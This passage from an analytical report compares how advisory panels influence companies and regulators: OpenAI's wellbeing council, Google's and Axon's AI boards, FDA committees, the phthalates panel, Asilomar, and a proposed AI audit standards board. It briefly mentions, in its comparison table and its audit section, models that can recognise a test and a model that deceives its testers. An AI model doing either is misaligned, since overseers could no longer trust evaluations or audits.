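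The strongest sign of the council's influence is that OpenAI said there was not yet enough evidence about attachment to erotic chatbots, which is close to what the council had told it in January. But staff had raised similar worries, and a company that wants to drop a troubled product may find it convenient to call for more research. The council most likely strengthened a case that others were already making, and its objections may have had more influence after the press reported them.

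The mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and the existing limits on erotic content remained. OpenAI has kept working with the council, and its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits members with helping to develop a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user may need support. OpenAI now lists six council members, two fewer than before. One of the two no longer listed is Sara Johansen, whom OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. As an employee, she can take part in decisions she could previously only comment on, but the council has lost an outside member.

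### Google's council and Axon's board

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council to advise on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before the council had met.

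Google's council had no chance to give advice. The company had chosen the members without winning its employees' support, and it had no procedure for handling objections to a member. OpenAI's council did not collapse immediately, but it has a similar weakness because OpenAI alone decides who sits on it.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an ethics board in 2018 and at first followed its advice. The board concluded in a 2019 report that face recognition was not reliable enough for use on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose at the time.

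Three years later, the board voted eight to four to advise against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Within weeks, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to put such drones in schools, although board members had urged the company to hold back. Nine of the 12 members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

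The resignations were effective partly because members explained them in public. But members who resign can't object to the next plan. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began to test Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The technology had improved since 2019, so the board's old advice may no longer have applied, but the board was no longer there to reassess it.

### What gives a company panel influence

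Four conditions help to explain why companies followed some of this advice and resisted the rest:

| Advice | When the company asked | What the advisers could examine | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | Before retraining the model | The model's replies | OpenAI's summary of the results |
| Parental controls | While developing them | Not disclosed | OpenAI's summary of the advice |
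| Erotic chat | Three months after announcing it | A briefing on its progress | The objections, through the press |
| Face recognition on Axon cameras | Before deciding whether to sell it | Evidence on how well it worked | The board's own report |
| Taser drones in schools | Shortly before announcing them | Details of an earlier, narrower police trial | The members' reasons for resigning |

The fourth condition, a duty to answer, is missing from the table because none of the companies had one.

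Timing seems to matter most. Companies followed advice on all three subjects they raised before settling on a plan, but at first went ahead with their plans on the two they had already decided. By January 2026, OpenAI could not follow its council without withdrawing a public promise its chief executive had made. But timing may partly reflect whether a company wants advice, since one that does will ask early and one that has made up its mind may consult only for appearances.

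Access to data determines how specific a panel's advice can be. Clinicians who read hundreds of replies could say which ones were dangerous and write better versions. A council that hears only a briefing can warn that minors will get in, but it needs the error rate to say how many. With that rate, it could ask OpenAI to set a maximum acceptable error rate before launch, a choice similar to the one between settings in the distress detector example.

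Even good data may not be enough to change a product. OpenAI's safety researchers worked with MIT on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. They found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, and suggested prompting people to take breaks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea stalled for months until reports emerged of severe harm to some users. The criticism had some merit, because people who are already struggling may use ChatGPT more. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so OpenAI could have tried it while it looked for better evidence.

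The right to publish gives advisers some power over a company that ignores them. Axon's board could put its reasons on record, whereas the public learned of the OpenAI council's opposition only through a newspaper. Council members do speak in public. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) covers an October event at which Mathilde Cerioli, a council member, joined a panel on teenagers and AI. But OpenAI hosted the event and one of its executives moderated, which made it a poor place to announce a disagreement. A right to publish may also lead a company to share less with its advisers, since they might reveal what they learn. A reasonable compromise would let the company remove trade secrets from a report but not criticism.

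A company could promise to publish its panel's objection, and its own reasons for going ahead, before it releases a product the panel opposes. The burden would be small. The company would still make the final decision, and outsiders could judge whether it had addressed the objection. The promise would be more useful if the company couldn't quietly drop it, so a regulator might make it a condition of approval, or an insurer a condition of coverage.

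A simpler explanation for much of this pattern may be that companies accept advice when it costs them little money. Improving replies to people in distress took OpenAI some research time and reduced its legal risk. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, and reminders to take a break might reduce ChatGPT use. Axon's decision on face recognition is a partial exception because the company gave up a possible product, although one that might have embarrassed it by misidentifying people. There are too few cases to separate the effect of cost from that of timing or publicity. A clearer test would be a case in which a company consulted a panel early, gave it full data and allowed it to publish, and the panel then advised against something profitable.

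## What longer-lived panels in other fields show

AI panels are too young for anyone to know whether their influence will last. Three American examples from other fields have longer records, and each had a different power. The advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote in public on new drugs, but the agency can overrule them. A law required a regulator to act on the report of an expert panel on chemicals in toys. At Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists set limits on their own research, and the US government built on those limits when it wrote its guidelines.

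### Public votes that the FDA can overrule

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later decisions. The two matched 88% of the time. Earlier studies found agreement rates of 78% for 2008 to 2015 and 72% for decisions on new drugs from 1997 to 2006.

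Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because advisers and officials both usually favour approval. The advisers backed 71% of new drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78%, so their decisions would match about 62% of the time even if they were unrelated (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22), which is well below the actual rate.

When the FDA departs from a vote on a new drug, the direction depends on how long one waits:

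| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Advisers against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After a year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that its advisers supported and approved eight that they opposed, so it looked stricter than its advisers. By November 2022, it was holding back only five of the drugs they supported and had approved 20 that they opposed, so it looked more lenient. A drug approved after a negative vote typically waited almost two years, often long enough for new trial results. But the agency did not ask a committee to vote again on any of those 20 drugs. It held second votes on eight others. Six of these had received a negative vote the first time, and all six received a positive vote the second time.

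A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the advisers changed anything. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may simply predict what the FDA was going to do, or that the agency may arrange the meeting to get the answer it wants. The agency could do this through its choice of temporary members, who made up half of the participants between 2017 and 2021. But *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's decisions only slightly more often than permanent members' did (87.5% against 80.7%), a gap that chance could explain.

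A bigger limit is that the agency decides when to ask its advisers, who can't object to a drug they never see. The agency held 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

Public voting does make it harder for an agency to overrule its experts. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisory committee had voted almost unanimously against it. The FDA had the legal right to approve the drug, but the vote had made the committee's opposition public. Three members resigned, and the agency faced months of criticism. One of the three, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the 2023 study.

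### Who pays the FDA's advisers

Financial ties are common among the scientists on these committees. In a 2014 study of votes from 1997 to 2011, the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about a 63% chance of voting for it, compared with 52% for members in general. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. This supports the argument that competing interests offset one another, though a panel can balance them only if it knows about every tie.

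The industry ties of members who represent patients and consumers have had less attention. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies in the year of the meeting. At about 11%, the money came from the maker of the drug under review.

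Members often did not mention these groups at the meeting. The FDA can give a member permission to take part despite a tie that might look like bias. It does so at 27% of meetings but has never published these permissions. Nobody has shown that the ties changed a decision. A patient representative has one vote on a committee of about 15, so that vote matters only when the result is close.

A vote in July 2026 shows how much a panel's advice depends on who chooses its members. An FDA committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids that the FDA has not approved as drugs but that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favours. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported little solid evidence that they work or are safe. Some committee members promote such products, as Perrone (2026) had reported before the vote in *FDA panel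 on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. FDA staff had also raised concerns about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Voting in public can lend authority to a panel's bad advice, even though it can also embarrass officials who ignore good advice.

### A regulator that had to act

Phthalates are chemicals that soften plastic, and some disrupt male reproductive development in rats. In 2008 Congress permanently banned three phthalates, at concentrations above 0.1%, from toys and child care products such as teething rings. It provisionally banned three more from child care products and toys that fit in a child's mouth. The law also told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to convene a Chronic Hazard Advisory Panel and to issue a final rule within 180 days of receiving the panel's report.

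The law protected the panel's independence better than the FDA's rules protect its committees. The National Academy of Sciences nominated the members, who could not take pay from, or have a substantial financial interest in, any company that makes or sells consumer products.

People absorb phthalates from food and many other sources, so the panel had to consider their combined effect. CPSC's *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* (2017) explains the method. For each chemical *i*, the panel divided a person's exposure *Eᵢ* by the level *Lᵢ* at which it considered the risk negligible, and then added up the results:

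hazard index = Σ *Eᵢ* / *Lᵢ*

Harm is possible when the index is above 1. Someone exposed to three phthalates, each at 40% of its negligible-risk level, has an index of 1.2, although no single exposure would cause concern. The panel found that about 10% of pregnant women and 5% of infants had an index above 1.

The panel recommended keeping the provisional ban on one phthalate, known as DINP, lifting it on two others, and banning four more. The CPSC voted three to two to do all of this and to extend the ban on DINP to toys of any size. Some companies had objected that the agency could not legally hand its decision to a panel. The law required the CPSC to act but not to agree with the panel, and the agency accepted that it could not just "rubber-stamp" the report. Its staff checked the panel's conclusions against newer data.

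The process took more than nine years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2008 | The law passes |
| February 2009 | The permanent and provisional bans take effect |
| December 2009 | The CPSC appoints seven panel members |
| April 2010 | The panel first meets |
| April 2012 | The panel's report is due |
| July 2014 | The panel delivers its report |
| January 2015 | The final rule is due |
| October 2017 | The CPSC publishes the final rule |
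| April 2018 | The rule takes effect |

The panel was 27 months late, and the CPSC then took 33 months longer than the law allowed. Campaigners sued over the missed deadline. According to the National Law Review, a court-approved settlement in August 2017 provided that the case would end once the CPSC issued its rule. The CPSC did so two months later. Without a legal duty to act, the campaigners would have had nothing to enforce. By contrast, an official who closes a qualified alert from the EU's Scientific Panel has not missed any deadline.

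The delay also made the evidence out of date. The panel had estimated pregnant women's exposure from samples taken in 2005 and 2006. By 2017 exposure had fallen, and far fewer women had a hazard index above 1. The CPSC kept the ban because some still did. Manufacturers challenged the rule, and in 2021 a federal appeals court held that the agency should have let the public comment on this changed justification and weighed the cost of the DINP ban. The court left the rule in force while the agency did both. CPSC's *Prohibition of Children's Toys and Child Care Articles Containing Specified Phthalates* (2022) records the agency's decision to keep the rule.

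### What changed in the toys

Toys changed well before the final rule. To inform the panel, CPSC chemists tested 63 toys and child care products while the provisional bans were in force, and found phthalates in only two. One was a ball made of 42% DINP, which was legal because it was too big to fit in a child's mouth. The final rule extended the DINP ban to larger toys like this one. Congress deserves most of the credit for the wider change because it banned the chemicals before it asked the experts. Manufacturers deserve some because they removed phthalates from teethers and rattles in 1999.

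Manufacturers switched to other softeners, which scientists had studied less. The panel found no proof that the substitutes it reviewed were dangerous, but noted gaps in the data. When NPR asked several dozen toy companies which substitutes they used, most would not say. *Time-trends in human urinary concentrations of phthalates and substitutes DEHT and DINCH* found that Americans' exposure to phthalates generally fell between 2009 and 2019, while their exposure to two substitutes rose.

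It is hard to say how much of the fall in exposure came from the toy rules. *Staff Responses to Request for Comments on Final Rule* (Boniface, Babich and colleagues, 2022) also points to foreign regulations, public awareness and the removal of phthalates from flooring. It estimates that complying with the DINP ban costs at most $934,500 a year, in a country that imports over $20 billion worth of toys. The low cost made the advice easier to follow, as it did with several of the company panels.

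### Scientists who set their own limits

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species into "recombinant" DNA. Some worried that they might give a common gut bacterium the ability to spread cancer. Leading scientists called for a pause in the riskiest experiments, and researchers widely observed it. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar to decide how work could resume.

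They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and a few were too dangerous to do at all. In June 1976, only 16 months later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this approach. The guidelines were binding on scientists it funded, but the NIH relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

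The scientists' motives were partly defensive. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that if they did not act, "there would be others who would step in" with less knowledge of the subject, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Critics say the meeting succeeded by avoiding the hardest questions. One of its four non-scientists later brought many of the leaders back to Asilomar, and writes in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they broadly agreed the original meeting had worked only because the organisers deliberately limited it to safety, leaving out biological weapons and the altering of human genes. The limit was defensible, because a meeting of a few days could hardly have settled the ethics of changing human beings. But people later did harm by treating an agreement on laboratory precautions as if it had settled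 whether and how society should use the technology.

An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's model of self-regulation won scientists some freedom at first but eventually led to distrust. Some of that distrust appeared at once. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents to review them. The residents were not specialists, but they could evidently handle the question. After months of hearings, they let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

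Asilomar's rules were also designed for university laboratories. OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* notes that standards for the biotechnology industry's products came later. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

### Which features carry over to AI

| | Drugs | Phthalates in toys | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders test it? | Yes, in clinical trials | Yes, in any competent laboratory | They could check precautions, but not yet the danger | Partly; replies vary, and some models can recognise a test |
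| How fast does it change? | A drug stays the same | A toy stays the same | Over years | Over weeks or months |
| Is there an agreed measure of harm? | Mostly, such as deaths or symptoms | Yes, the hazard index | No | For a few harms |
| Who holds the evidence? | Companies, which must give it to the FDA | Largely public bodies | The scientists themselves | Mostly companies |

Companies hold most of the evidence about drugs, as they do about AI. But a drug company can't sell a new drug until it has given the FDA its trial results, and committee meetings sometimes disclose data that would otherwise stay confidential. The requirement to hand over results comes from a law rather than from anything special about drugs, so legislators could copy it for AI. It is probably the most useful feature of the FDA's system, and the committees would know much less without it.

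The toy panel depended less on companies because government scientists could buy toys and measure phthalates in people's urine. Outsiders can test a released chatbot in a similar way, as clinicians did for DistressBench. But a chatbot may change after the test, unlike a toy or the lamps that Underwriters Laboratories tested. Outsiders also can't buy a model that a company uses only internally.

The phthalates panel process would be far too slow for AI. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in June 2017. If a panel process had begun that month and taken as long, it would have produced its rule in August 2026.

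The provisional ban is a better idea to borrow, because it protected children while the experts deliberated and gave manufacturers a reason to want an answer. But the bans on two of the chemicals lasted until 2018, even though the panel had concluded in 2014 that they were unnecessary. In AI, a similar mistake could keep a useful product off the market for several generations of models, so a provisional limit would need an expiry date that officials could not quietly extend.

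A rule that names one harm tends to fix only that harm, and this is a risk in both fields. Toy makers replaced the phthalates named in the law with chemicals it did not name, and chatbot developers have improved replies about suicide much more than replies about eating disorders or drugs.

People can agree on how to measure a harm and still disagree about what to do. Two of the five commissioners voted against the phthalates rule although they had the same hazard index as the other three, but the index at least gave them a number to dispute. Panels on AI could develop comparable measures for frequent harms, such as missed signs of distress. They are much further from a measure for loss of control, because there are few cases to count.

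Like the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975, AI researchers work on a new technology with uncertain dangers, and in 2017 they met at the same place and agreed on a list of principles. But a voluntary pause would be harder to maintain in AI. The NIH could enforce the 1975 limits by withholding grants, and few of the scientists yet had products to sell, while the leading AI developers rely on private money and compete for customers.

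### A standing board for AI audits

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a permanent board that keeps revising how auditors work, modelled on the institutions of older fields but without their fixed rules. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, they argue that writing more standards for checking AI systems is "actively harmful" because the standards conflict and soon go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and create images, so an audit designed for its first release would have missed much of what it could do by then.

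The board would have auditors examine how a company builds its models, from data collection to monitoring after release, as well as the finished product. Manheim and colleagues take each part of this from another field:

- Drug regulators inspect the manufacturing process and publish the results.
- Financial auditors see a company's private records without revealing its secrets.
- Aviation authorities ask employees whether their employer takes safety seriously.
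- Managers of crewed spaceflight gave junior staff more power to stop work when they noticed a problem.

The proposal addresses two of the differences in the table. A standing board can keep up with change better than a panel that reports once, and auditors with inside access can see evidence that companies hold. The proposal does less to address the lack of agreed measures of harm. Accountants can disagree about how to value a company, but they all measure value in money. An AI auditor may have to decide whether a model that deceives its testers once in 1,000 attempts is acceptable, and a board can't settle that by improving the audit method.

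Financial auditing is also a warning. The American accounting profession had written its own auditing standards for decades when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board that writes auditing standards for listed companies and can inspect and punish audit firms. The profession had lacked a strong outside body to check its auditors, so an AI board that could only write standards might repeat the failure.

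A board might also add to the confusion it is supposed to end. ISO, the European committees, AIUC and several US states already set or plan requirements for AI, and none of them has to defer to a new board. Constant revision also causes problems, because a company that passed an audit in spring could fail in autumn without changing anything, and an insurer or a court could not easily tell how much weight to give the earlier pass. The board could reduce this problem by dating each version and giving companies a fixed period to adapt, though a serious new danger might require faster changes.

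Manheim and colleagues accept that industry has captured regulators in other fields, and that conflicting national rules for medicines have hurt poorer countries most. They believe a new board could learn from these problems, and they want people harmed by AI to help decide what auditors examine. But a board that revises its methods every few months needs members who know the latest models, and most of those people work for the developers. The toy panel could exclude anyone with a substantial stake in the industry because enough toxicologists worked elsewhere. An AI board with the same rule would have far fewer candidates, so it would need enough money to hire specialists away from the developers and keep them.
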